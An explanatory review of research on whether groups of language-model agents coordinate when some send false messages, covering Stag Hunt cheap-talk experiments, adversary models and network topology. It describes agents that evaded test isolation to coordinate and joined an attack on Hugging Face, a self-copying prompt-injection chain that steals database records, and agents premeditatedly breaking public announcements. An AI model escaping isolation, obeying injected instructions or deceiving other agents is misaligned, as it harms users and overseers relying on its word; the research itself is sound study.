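# Can groups of language-model agents coordinate when some send false messages? Cheap talk, Byzantine agents and communication networks

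## What the problem is: agents that coordinate by messages they cannot check

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. A developer can turn one into an agent by giving it a role, rules and a record of what has happened so far, and by treating what it writes as a message or a move. Developers increasingly run LLM agents in groups that coordinate mostly by sending each other messages. Nothing guarantees that an ordinary message is true. The research problem is whether a group can still coordinate when some members send false messages, and how the answer depends on who receives whose messages.

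In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents play a Stag Hunt. Each agent sends one word to the others, and then all four simultaneously choose to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, and an agent that hunts stag while any other hunts hare gets 0. In the first round of one trial, all four agents sent cooperative words, but Agent 2 sent "stag" and then hunted hare. It got 3 points, and the other three, which had hunted stag, got 0. Before the second round, Agent 2 sent "stag" again, while the others sent "commit", "Stag" and "commit". The other three then had to decide whether to believe Agent 2's message, which they could not check before choosing.

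### The basic terms

The Stag Hunt is a coordination game, meaning it has several stable outcomes and each player wants to match the others. One stable outcome is that all four players hunt stag, since no player gains by switching to hare alone. Another is that all four hunt hare, since a player that switches to stag alone loses its guaranteed points and gains nothing.

The messages that agents send before acting are cheap talk. Sending one takes no points from the sender and does not commit it to anything, and the receivers cannot check it before they must act. They can check it afterwards, since the record of each round shows who hunted what, but by then they have already lost the points. Cheap talk is worth protecting because it can work very well when no agent sets out to abuse it. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, ran the earlier version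 of this game with groups of four different models. Cooperation was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each agent sent one word per round.

Agent 2 was a Byzantine agent. A Byzantine agent may depart from the expected behaviour in any way, including lying, falling silent, acting at random, or equivocating, which means sending different messages to different recipients in the same round. The name comes from the Byzantine Generals Problem, a 1982 computer science puzzle about reaching agreement when some participants behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Agent 2's behaviour was much more limited, because El Mir and colleagues replaced the model with a short script that always sends "stag" and always hunts hare. It also cannot equivocate, because every message goes to all the agents.

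An honest agent is any agent that the experimenter has not assigned to be adversarial. The label doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. In another of El Mir and colleagues' trials, an honest agent running on OpenAI's model GPT-4o hunted hare in the first round, before any player had betrayed another. It wrote that all the players had sent some form of "stag", and its list of their messages included its own. To the other agents, that round would have looked the same as one with an additional liar.

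The group's communication graph has one node for each agent and an arrow from each sender to each agent that receives its messages. The round above used broadcast, where every agent receives every message. In a ring, each agent receives only its two neighbours' messages. In a star, one agent, the hub, receives every message, and the outer agents receive only the hub's. The graph determines how far a lie spreads and whether an honest agent has anything to compare it with. If the hub of a star lies, the outer agents have no other message to compare with the lie.

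### How a language model plays

In El Mir and colleagues' experiment, a controlling program runs the game and calls each model separately. Every call opens with the same system prompt, which tells the model to act as a rational game-playing agent and answer in a fixed machine-readable format. For the message stage, the program adds the agent's player number, its objective, the rules and the history of earlier rounds, and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a single word. After collecting all four words, it calls each model again for the action stage. It supplies the rules, the words and the history, and the model must give its reasoning and then choose "Hunt Stag" or "Hunt Hare". The program computes the points, adds the round to the history and starts the next round. Five rounds with four honest agents take 40 calls. If an answer does not fit the format, the program asks once more.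 If the second answer also fails, the researchers exclude that round from their statistics.

The model retains nothing between calls. An agent's only memory is the history that the program pastes in, so the agent can hold a past lie against another player only if the lie appears in that text. An experimenter who filters the history therefore also filters the agent's memory, which matters when some agents cannot receive messages from others.

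*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) merges the two stages of the game. Agents speak one after another in a fixed order, and each agent's public report of "stag" or "hare" is also its move. Each report includes a confidence score and a one-sentence justification. An agent sees only the system prompt and the public transcript of what earlier speakers have said.

The wording of the prompt also matters. El Mir and colleagues gave each agent the sole objective of maximising its personal score. Liu and colleagues asked each agent to help the group reach the best equilibrium and to consider whether it trusted what others had reported. In Madmoun and Lahlou's action stage, the template for the model's reasoning includes the question "Is it a trick?", so the experimenters introduced some of the suspicion in that game. Because the same model may act differently under different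 prompts, any finding about how LLM agents respond to lies is a finding about particular models under particular instructions.

In standard game theory, a message can change what the receiver believes about the sender's intentions, but it leaves the receiver's goals and way of reasoning unchanged. For an LLM agent playing this way, the message is part of the same text as the rules, the objective and the history, and the model computes its answer from all of it together. The message still carries information about what another agent means to do, but it can also steer the model in ways that have little to do with its content. For example, the GPT-4o agent that hunted hare in the first round noted in its written reasoning that the players had spelled "stag" differently and that the "variations in capitalization could indicate uncertainty", then recommended the safe choice. No theory of cheap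 talk would have predicted that capitalization would appear in the reasoning, although written reasoning is weak evidence of what caused a model's choice.

El Mir and colleagues go further and call a false "stag" structurally equivalent to prompt injection, an attack that plants text in a model's input to make it do what the attacker wants. The comparison seems about half right. In both cases an adversary's text enters the prompt of a model that has no independent way to judge it. But a classical injection overrides the model's instructions, while a false "stag", as El Mir and colleagues point out, works by creating a false belief. A model that hunts stag after reading four cooperative words is still following its instructions. A one-word message also leaves little room for anything except deception, so these experiments mostly measure how agents cope with it.

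Wider channels give false messages more ways to mislead. In Liu and colleagues' game, a false report comes with a plausible sentence of justification, which a second call to the same model is asked to write. In working systems, agents exchange whole paragraphs, files and plans. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent LLM systems and describes attacks in which hostile content passes through honest specialist agents until it reaches one with privileged tools. It also cites work in which truthful reports lead a group to a false belief, so checking each message for lies would not be enough. According to *SoK*, the safety of a message depends partly on whether the receiver can still tell who sent it, where its content came from and what task it belongs to. The one-word game settles all of this in advance, because the program labels each word with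 its sender and no agent can forge the label.

### Agreement and success

Experiments on lying agents can measure whether the honest agents still agree with each other or whether the joint action still succeeds. These two results are easy to confuse.

In the four-player game, success requires all four agents to hunt stag, so one agent that always hunts hare makes it impossible. The three honest agents can still agree, either by all switching to hare, which earns each of them 3 points a round, or by all continuing to hunt stag, which earns them nothing. The group can therefore score zero for success however well or badly its honest members behave.

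For this reason the Stag Hunt needs two measures. The group cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which every player chooses stag. The honest cooperation rate is the share of honest agents' choices that are stag. Even the honest rate is only a rough guide to agreement, because 50% could mean that half the agents always hunt stag and half never do, or that all of them switch between the two choices. Some experiments instead ask the agents to settle on a common value, which makes agreement the task itself. Consensus then means that all honest agents end with the same value.

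Liu and colleagues designed their experiment to score the agents' choices separately from the result of the hunt. The hunt does not require unanimity, and in the main setting it succeeds if at least three of the five agents hunt stag. After the models have chosen, the simulator picks some agents at random and switches their choices between stag and hare. The switched choices appear in the public transcript and count towards the result. When the simulator switched four of the five agents' choices, at least three models had originally chosen stag in 78% of rounds, but the hunt succeeded in only 12%.

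Most of that gap is arithmetic. If all five models choose stag and the simulator reverses four of them, only one stag hunter remains and the hunt fails, however much the agents trusted one another. The reversal can also turn enough choices of hare into stag to make a hunt succeed when the agents' own choices would have failed. The outcome of a hunt therefore doesn't show whether the agents chose to cooperate. The 78% doesn't measure honest behaviour alone, though, because it counts the original choices of the four reversed agents along with those of the single honest one, and all five may already have reacted to false reports earlier in the game. The reversed agents also did not intend to deceive anyone, which is why Liu and colleagues prefer to call them "corrupted".

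### Coordination by message at scale

LLM agents already coordinate by message in groups far larger than four or five. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during a test found a way to communicate on a shared message board. Roughly 1,200 of them sent over 70,000 messages and files there and organised large collective projects. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

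The incident shows how exposed a group of agents can be to a liar, but it doesn't test what a determined one would do, because those agents were mostly inclined to help each other. The board had no authentication, so any agent could post under any name, and one agent reported that it had impersonated another by accident. On 13 July, the last day METR examined, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 had posted public keys, and together they had sent 429 signed messages. Such a signature shows that a message comes from whoever first claimed the name, but not that the message is true. METR found an agent that seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

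A shared board is close to broadcast, but many large groups will be connected differently. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) discusses the July incident alongside Moltbook, a social platform only for agents, where hundreds of thousands of them form strongly hierarchical communities. It notes that earlier studies of how LLM populations form conventions mainly let every agent interact with every other, which is rare in deployed systems. In those systems, designers fix some of the links, agents seek out partners for particular tasks, and some agents are much more active than others. Results from fully connected groups may therefore not apply to deployed systems.

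### The order of work

An experimenter testing whether a particular group can coordinate despite false messages has to work in order, because the later measurements are hard to interpret without the earlier steps. The first step is to specify the game, since its payoffs determine what a believed message is worth and how many agents the joint action needs. The second is to specify exactly what the adversary may do. Theory can then identify failures that no protocol could have prevented, which should not be blamed on the models.

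It makes sense to run the agents only after that, and to run them without an adversary first, because some groups fail to coordinate even when no agent lies. The experimenter then adds a lying agent, first to the Stag Hunt and then to tasks where the agents must reach consensus. The next step is to vary the communication graph and what the agents know about it, and to measure how many agents that never change their minds are needed, and in which positions, to overturn an established convention. Defences come late, since testing one requires a known failure for it to prevent, and a defence may protect agreement without improving success. The last question is how far results from small games, many of them with older models, apply to deployed systems.

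## Choosing the game and working out what a message is worth

An agent that reads "stag" from three other players has to decide whether those messages make stag a better choice than hare. In El Mir and colleagues' game, the answer depends on a small table of payoffs.

| The agent's choice | All three others hunt stag | At least one other hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunt stag | 10 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

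Let q be the agent's estimate of the chance that all three others will hunt stag. Hunting stag then earns 10q points on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is the better choice only if q is above 0.3. Compared with hunting hare, an agent that rightly trusts the others to hunt stag gains 7 points and one that wrongly trusts them loses 3.

### How much trust the game demands

The threshold of 0.3 applies to the chance that all three of the others join at once. If each joins independently with probability p, then q is p³, and p must exceed about 0.67. An agent that gives each of the others a 50% chance of joining expects only 1.25 points from stag, so it should hunt hare.

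Larger groups require more trust. El Mir and colleagues repeated their experiment with two to six players. If the payoffs stay the same, the required p is 0.30 with two players, 0.55 with three, 0.74 with five and 0.79 with six, so an agent that becomes warier as the group grows may be reasoning correctly.

Independence is a questionable assumption for LLM agents. Copies of one model that read nearly the same prompt will tend to choose alike, and if their choices always match, q equals p and a p of 0.3 is enough. If instead at most one of the others fails to choose stag in any round, q is 3p − 2 and p must exceed 0.77. Filling a group with copies of one model may therefore make stag a safer choice before the agents send any messages.

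Suppose honest agents always keep their word, and an agent assigns probability s to one of the others being a saboteur who sends "stag" and hunts hare. The saboteur sends the same word as the honest agents, so reading it leaves s unchanged, and q is 1 − s. By the same arithmetic, stag is the better choice until s reaches 0.7, so even a fairly suspicious agent can reasonably hunt stag in the first round.

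After a betrayal, the agent has to judge whether the culprit will do it again. El Mir and colleagues' main adversary always does, so q is zero from then on. They also tested an adversary that hunts hare only half the time. If the agent is sure its two honest partners will hunt stag, it should keep hunting stag despite this adversary, which gives it an average of 5 points a round. If it is unsure of them, it should hunt stag only when each has a probability of at least 0.77 of joining.

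### When to believe a costless message

Game theorists have studied why anyone should believe a message when lying carries no direct penalty. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who knows a number and a receiver who doesn't know it but chooses an action that affects them both. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate a version of the model with a worker who wants her employer to think she is somewhat more able than she is.

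Suppose the worker's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she always wants the employer's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. Precise claims cannot work, because the employer would subtract 0.1 from them and she would raise her claims to compensate. Two vague messages can work if "low" means below 0.3 and "high" means above it. The employer then estimates 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A worker with ability 0.2 wants an estimate of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully sends "low". The cut-off falls as the exaggeration she wants grows, and once that exaggeration reaches 0.25, messages can no longer convey any information. More generally, Crawford and Sobel showed that, under certain assumptions, messages can convey more when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

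Even when the sender and receiver have identical preferences, there is always an equilibrium in which messages carry no information. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to avoid babbling, which means sending messages unrelated to what it knows. The receiver then has no reason to pay attention. Farrell and Rabin think people who share a language rarely behave this way, and instead start from the ordinary meaning of the words and ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. LLM agents also share a language, so babbling seems unlikely among them, but rationality alone doesn't rule it out.

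In the Stag Hunt, the message is about what the sender will do next. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such messages. A message is self-committing if the sender has a reason to do what it promised once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the message leads all the other agents to hunt stag, the sender earns 10 by joining them and less by staying away.

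Robert Aumann objects in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the message can fail the second test. Farrell and Rabin present his example as a game between two hunters.

| The hunter's choice | The other hunts stag | The other hunts rabbits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunt stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hunt rabbits | 8 | 7 |

A hunter who intends to hunt rabbits earns 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 otherwise. It therefore wants the other to hunt stag and will send "stag" whatever it plans to do itself. The listener learns only what the sender wants, which was already clear from the payoff table. The payoffs are also less favourable to hunting stag, which is the better choice only if the other hunter joins with a probability above 7/8. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of the argument but suspected that talk would still lead many hunters to choose stag.

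The objection does not apply to El Mir and colleagues' table, where a player who hunts hare scores 3 whatever the others do. In their example, Agent 2 gained nothing by falsely announcing "stag", and it would have scored 10 by hunting stag with the others. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to tell that lie. A player that tells it must be faulty, want to sabotage the group, want to finish ahead of the others, or have changed its mind after reading their messages. The experiment therefore tests how a group copes with sabotage, and provides little evidence about agents tempted to lie to raise their own scores. Such a table is a standard form of the game. Carlsson and van Damme (1991), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, define the safe strategy as one whose payoff is the same whatever the opponents do.

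Players would have a motive to lie if hunting hare paid 3 points plus 1 for each other player who hunts stag. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare would both still be stable, since a player who switched to hare while the others hunted stag would drop from 10 points to 6. But a hare hunter would earn 6 points if all three others believed its "stag" message and hunted stag, and only 3 if none did. The honest agents would also need more confidence in each other to hunt stag, with p at about 0.82 instead of 0.67.

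Some LLM experiments already use payoff tables that reward lying. In the Stag Hunt used in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), two players get 5 points each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. A hare hunter can therefore gain 2 points by falsely promising to hunt stag, if the promise persuades the other player to switch from hare to stag. The same lie gains nothing in El Mir and colleagues' Stag Hunt, so the two experiments test different kinds of trust.

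### What people did in the laboratory

Economists have tested these arguments on people playing in pairs. They planted no liars, so every false message came from a subject's own decision.

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared one-way messages, where only one player announces an intention, with two-way messages, where both do. In one of the games, the safe choice paid 800 points whatever the other player did, and the risky one paid 1,000 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs reached the better outcome 0% of the time without messages, 53% with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages. But in another type of game that Cooper and colleagues tested, which included a cooperative strategy, one-way messages helped while two-way messages did not always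 reduce coordination failures.

That 800-point game couldn't test Aumann's objection, because a safe player gained nothing when the other took the risk. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared it with a game that could. In the second game, a safe player earned 700 if the other also played safe and 900 if the other took the risk. The 160 subjects each played ten rounds against different opponents, with or without two-way messages. Without messages, subjects in both games drifted to the safe choice. With messages, most announced the risky choice in both games. When both players announced it, both followed through 137 times out of 148 in the first game, but only 32 times out of 130 in the second.

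That is good evidence for Aumann, although the second game also raised the belief threshold from 0.80 to 0.875, which gave subjects slightly more reason to play safe even if messages were just as credible. This change looks too small to explain the difference in behaviour, especially since subjects made similar choices in the two games without messages.

Charness found much less support for the objection. He used one-way written messages and three versions of a game in which a player who chooses the safe option does gain when the other takes the risk. Across his treatments, 252 students played ten periods with changing partners. Pairs reached the better outcome 86% of the time with messages and 16% without. Senders who promised to make the risky choice did so in 296 of 315 cases. He also tested the payoff tables from both earlier studies using his own one-way procedure.

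| Experiment | Messages | Does a safe player gain from the other's risk? | Better outcome, with messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooper and colleagues | one-way | no | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | two-way | no | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | two-way | no | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | two-way | yes | 18.5% |
| Charness, own tables | one-way | yes | 86% |
| Charness, Clark and colleagues' second table | one-way | yes | 84% |
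| Charness, Cooper and colleagues' table | one-way | no | 72% |

With identical payoffs, Clark and colleagues got 18.5% and Charness got 84%. Charness suggests that one-way messages may be easier to interpret, that people may trust writing more than a computer message, or that the students in Barcelona and Manchester expected different things of each other. He could not tell which mattered. The human results therefore don't give a reliable estimate of the effect of a motive to lie.

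The motive does show up in Charness's data among senders who went on to play safe. When a lie could gain them nothing, 20 of 23 said beforehand that they would play safe, compared with 11 of 30 when a lie could help them. These senders were few; most in both games promised the risky choice and then made it. When Charness switched to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, senders promised cooperation 71 times and kept the promise 7 times. So his subjects were willing to break a written promise when the payoffs favoured it.

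The order of moves and messages also mattered. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's objection is compelling if players choose their move before their message, but much less clear if they send the message first. Charness tested this by making senders commit to a move before writing, and receivers knew this. The rate of the better outcome fell from 86% to 38%, and only 84 of 147 promises to make the risky choice were true. Two of the six groups settled almost entirely on the risky choice and two on the safe one, so the average does not describe any group well.

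Honest LLM agents of the kind El Mir and colleagues used send their messages before they choose a move. The model retains nothing between calls, so a message is at best a forecast of what a later call will choose. The scripted adversary, by contrast, already has a move when it sends its message, because the script fixes that move before the game begins.

A level of unreliability that might be tolerable in a pair can also make stag a bad choice in a larger group that requires unanimity. After both players had announced the risky choice, 96% of choices were risky in Clark and colleagues' first game and 50% in their second. At those rates, three independent partners would all join 89% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. In the four-player Stag Hunt, stag is worth choosing only if the chance that all three join is at least 30%.

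### Unanimity, thresholds and games without stakes

An experimenter can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a different game. In a stag hunt that succeeds only if every agent cooperates, one agent that is certain to defect makes success impossible. An honest agent that has identified the defector should therefore hunt hare, so a fall in cooperation among honest agents may be a sign of good play.

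Suppose instead that three stag hunters out of four are enough, and each of them then gets 10. The three honest agents can succeed despite one certain defector, who gets 3. An honest agent that knows who the defector is needs both honest partners to join, so hunting stag is worthwhile if p² exceeds 0.3, or p exceeds about 0.55. Hunting stag can now be the right response to a liar, and the honest agents' behavior determines whether they succeed. The group cooperation rate would still be zero because it requires every player to hunt stag, so the experimenter must also count successful hunts.

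In general, if a hunt needs m of n players and f of them are certain to defect, success is possible only if m is no greater than n − f. With payoffs of 10, 3 and 0, the required p looks like this:

| Stag hunters needed | p needed, no certain defector | p needed from each honest partner, one known defector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 4 | 0.67 | success is impossible |
| 3 of 4 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
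| 3 of 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

A lower threshold makes the game less useful for testing messages, because agents need them less. When three of four are enough, even an agent that gives each of the others a 50% chance of choosing stag expects 5 points from stag, against 3 from hare. The group might then cooperate without any messages, and a false one would have little to disrupt. Raising the hare payoff to 6 restores the need for messages. The required p becomes 0.57 with no certain defector and 0.77 with one known defector, and the three honest agents can still succeed.

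Other tasks have no payoffs. For example, agents can exchange proposals until they agree on a number. An honest agent whose goal is agreement has no reason to misstate its number, and a liar cannot make success impossible just by refusing to join, because consensus counts only the honest agents. But an agent loses no points by believing a lie, so there is no belief threshold to calculate, and any reason to avoid being misled has to come from the prompt. The naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to use the same name, is better suited to studying how a convention spreads through a population and how a minority can overturn it.

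Games with openly conflicting goals are closer to much real bargaining, but they make a planted liar hard to study. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players fight over a map, only one can win, and they strike private, non-binding deals. A mixture of six LLMs sent a deceptive message in 20.2% of negotiations, judging by the agents' own written rationales, although the experimenters had not assigned any of them to lie. If an experimenter added an adversary, its lies would be mixed in with those of agents that were only trying to win.

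## Deciding what the adversary may do

An adversary that can choose its words, stay silent or tell different agents different things might do more damage, or a different kind of damage, than a script that always sends "stag" and then hunts hare. Readers can therefore conclude little from a result about "Byzantine agents" unless the experimenter specifies what those agents control and what their goal is.

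Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting points for an attacker: controlling content outside the group, acting as an authorised user, controlling one or more of the agents, or controlling shared machinery such as the coordinator or message router. Most experiments with coordination games let the adversary control some of the agents and nothing else. This includes the lying hub in El Mir and colleagues' star network, because the experiment's program, rather than the hub, withholds the other agents' messages. In a working system, the hub may relay those messages, so it could also drop or rewrite them.

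### The main choices

El Mir and colleagues' main script makes the same attack in every trial, so any variation comes from the honest agents. But the script can't adapt. It sends "stag" in the fifth round just as it did in the first, whereas a cleverer liar might keep its word for a while to win back trust.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), a language model plays the adversary. The agents propose whole numbers, with public reasons, until they agree on one. The adversary's secret goal is to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, and it can read the history and keep private notes. If such an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the honest agents were robust or the adversary was inept. The attack also depends on the adversary's instructions. This one wins if the deadline passes without agreement, and it is told that voting to continue is usually best.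 The failed groups mostly ran out of time, which is the outcome it was instructed to seek. An adversary told to steer the group towards a particular number might have caused different failures.

How often the adversary defects affects how much the other agents can learn about it. If its script always hunts hare, they can predict its next move after one betrayal. El Mir and colleagues' second script hunts hare only half the time, so the other agents can't reliably predict its next move from its past ones. In about 3% of five-round trials, it would not defect at all.

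The lie and the defection do separate damage. An agent that announced "hare" and then hunted it would also make the joint hunt impossible, but three honest agents that believed it could switch to hare and get 3 points each. If they believe a false "stag" instead, they get nothing, so the lie alone loses them 9 points in total. El Mir and colleagues had no open defector to compare with their liar. In Berdoz and colleagues' task, the adversary has no starting number, so its proposals are not strictly false, but it fakes the reasoning behind them.

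Neither experiment lets the adversary equivocate. Berdoz and colleagues also rule out forged identities and suppressed messages, although their adversary may abstain. These limits make bad results more informative than good ones. A more powerful adversary could make the same attacks, so a group that fails against the restricted adversary can also fail against the stronger one. But withstanding the restricted adversary doesn't show that a group would withstand equivocation.

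Multiple adversaries don't have to work together. El Mir and colleagues' two scripted adversaries act independently, and Berdoz and colleagues' prompts don't tell adversaries who the other adversaries are or offer them a private channel. Even so, having more adversaries makes it harder for honest agents to end the game, which stops only when about two-thirds of all agents vote to stop. If the adversaries never vote to stop, six of the eight honest agents must do so when there is one adversary, and all eight must when there are three or four. In open systems, agents may also join or create new agents during a run. Yang and colleagues point out that a claim to tolerate a given share of adversaries then depends on who counts as a member.

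An adversary that knows how the group defends itself can misbehave without triggering the defense. For example, if honest agents ignore any agent that has broken its word twice, the adversary can break its word once and keep it from then on. Neither El Mir and colleagues nor Berdoz and colleagues tested this kind of adversary.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) planted hostile instructions in documents that agents read, while *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned no adversary.

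| Experiment | What drives the misleading behaviour | When it occurs | What misleads the others | How many adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| El Mir and colleagues, main script | fixed script | every round | a word that the action contradicts | 1 or 2 of 4 |
| El Mir and colleagues, second script | script with a random choice | about half of rounds | the same, when it defects | 1 of 4 |
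| Liu and colleagues | simulator reverses a model's choice | when the simulator selects the agent | the public report, which is also the move | 4 of 5 in one setting |
| Berdoz and colleagues | language model with a secret goal | when the model chooses | proposals with insincere reasons | 1 to 4, plus 8 honest agents |
| Lee and Tiwari | instructions planted in a document | after an agent reads them | text that replaces the reader's task | spreads from 1 |
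| Shi and colleagues | language models told to maximise their own outcome | when each model chooses | an announcement that the action contradicts | none assigned |

### Errors, stubbornness and takeover

An honest agent can mislead its group by mistake. El Mir and colleagues found that in 29 of 12,600 reasoning traces from honest agents, the model argued for one action and then chose the other. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 concluded that hunting stag was safest and then chose hare. Such an error looks like a betrayal to the other players. If these errors are independent and evenly spread, at least one will occur in about one of every 22 five-round trials with four honest agents.

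A stubborn agent may be entirely truthful. The committed agents in studies of conventions always promote and use the same name, so checking their messages for lies would find nothing, but they can still pull a group towards that name.

Lee and Tiwari's attack takes over agents through instructions hidden in a web page, PDF or email. An agent that follows them drops its original instructions, does something for the attacker and copies the attacker's instructions into its own output, where the next agent will read them. In the data-theft version, a document reader passes the instructions to an agent with database access. That agent adds private records to them, and a third agent writes code to send the records to the attacker.

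Lee and Tiwari tried this in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents saw only part of the message history, attacks that did not copy themselves struggled to compromise more than two agents. Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town where agents talk in pairs. The self-copying text took over all 10 agents in about five turns, and all 50 agents in a larger town in about 11 turns. To spread this way, the text also had to make the agents' memory system rate it as important; otherwise it died out.

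*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a wider range of attacks, using 14 kinds of injection on a six-agent system built to resemble one in production. The injections succeeded 31.2% of the time without four architectural defences and 4.2% of the time with them. Yang and colleagues add that an injection may stay with the agent that first reads it, so a successful attack on one member isn't evidence that groups are more vulnerable than single agents.

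### Is a false "stag" a prompt injection?

A false "stag" message misleads the agent that receives it without overriding its instructions, so the agent needs a different kind of protection than it does against prompt injection. El Mir and colleagues nonetheless call the two "structurally equivalent", citing Lee and Tiwari's attack.

A model that never followed instructions in other agents' messages would be immune to Lee and Tiwari's attack. It could still be misled by a false "stag" message, because in the first round a cooperative message is real evidence that the sender will cooperate.

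How well a lie works also depends on the payoffs and the sender's record. If the hare payoff rose from 3 to 9.5, a sensible agent would need to be 95% sure of the others before hunting stag, and one more "stag" message might not persuade it. An order to ignore the game's rules should work about as well at either payoff, so varying the payoff would be one way to test the claim. Agents that have seen a sender betray the group also have a reason to discount its next "stag" message, whereas an injected order does not depend on the sender's reputation.

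The distinction is less clear in actual models. One of El Mir and colleagues' agents, running on Qwen2.5-72B, had lost out to the same saboteur for four rounds. It noted the saboteur's record, suggested that the repeated cooperative messages might show growing trust, and hunted stag again. If that reasoning reflects what drove the choice, the agent gave the messages far more weight than they deserved as evidence. It was still making a poor inference rather than obeying the sender, but the attacker got much the same result as if it had obeyed.

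Labelling text as coming from another agent may help a model avoid treating it as an order. The label doesn't help against a false "stag" message, because the reader already knows that another agent sent it. To judge whether the message is true, the reader needs the sender's track record or some way to make promises binding. Where agents can write whole paragraphs, one message could contain both a lie and an injected instruction.

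### Agents that break their word without an assigned role

In *When Agents Lie*, which won a best-paper award at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, in single-model and mixed groups. Each of the 126 conditions had 20 trials. In each round, every agent writes a private plan, announces a choice publicly in turn, reads all the announcements and then makes its actual choice. Every agent is prompted to maximise its own outcome, but none is assigned to deceive.

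An agent breaks its announcement if it does something other than what it announced. Shi and colleagues call the break premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from the announcement. The table shows the share of choices in single-model groups that broke an announcement and, in brackets, the share of those breaks that were premeditated.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
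| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diner's Dilemma: diners split the bill equally | 96.7% (>99%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (>99%) |
| El Farol Bar: going pays only if under half go | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: overfishing ruins the lake | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: all lose unless someone volunteers | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
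| Public Goods: players can free-ride on a shared pool | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

Each model's honesty depended on the game. Claude never broke an announcement in Weakest Link but broke most of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Weakest Link is the closest of the six games to a Stag Hunt, because high effort is worthwhile only if everyone else makes it too. GPT and Claude each broke their fewest announcements there, and Llama its second fewest. This suggests that models may lie less when the game gives them little reason to, though one game is weak evidence. Keeping promises did not guarantee success, since GPT groups averaged only 0.62 of a possible 5 points in Weakest Link.

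In 13 of the 17 conditions where agents broke their word, most of the breaks were premeditated. The evidence for planning is weaker than it looks, because the program shows each agent its own plan again before it announces and before it acts, which encourages it to follow the plan. The planning prompt also asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect what the model is computing. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supplied the announcements themselves in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, an earlier study of one-round games, so that study could not show whether a model planned to break its word.

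*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a follow-up by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, removed some of these cues. Its GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources and talked freely, and their prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. Even among agents with fully aligned goals, 28.65% of messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% among competitive agents, so the original protocol is not the only source of deception.

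An agent can break its announcement without hurting anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, ordering the expensive dish gains a diner 3.80 points whatever the others do and takes 1.20 points from each of them. Each diner gets 2 points if everyone orders the expensive dish and 3 if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT agents promised to order cheap but ordered expensive, and got 2 points each. Llama agents announced expensive but ordered cheap, and averaged 2.99. Claude agents ordered expensive almost throughout. They broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, because by then they had mostly stopped promising to order cheap.

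Mixing models produced large differences in payoff from the first round. One Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points per round in the Diner's Dilemma, against 2.62 for the Claude agents. The conference abstract by Shi and colleagues reports gaps of up to 5.00 points, which is the fixed difference between an expensive and a cheap order in a single round. The largest average gap for this game in the full paper is 4.49, when a GPT agent announced last among four Llama agents. When a lone Llama agent spoke last, its deficit grew from 1.55 to 2.45 among GPT agents and from 2.60 to 2.77 among Claude agents.

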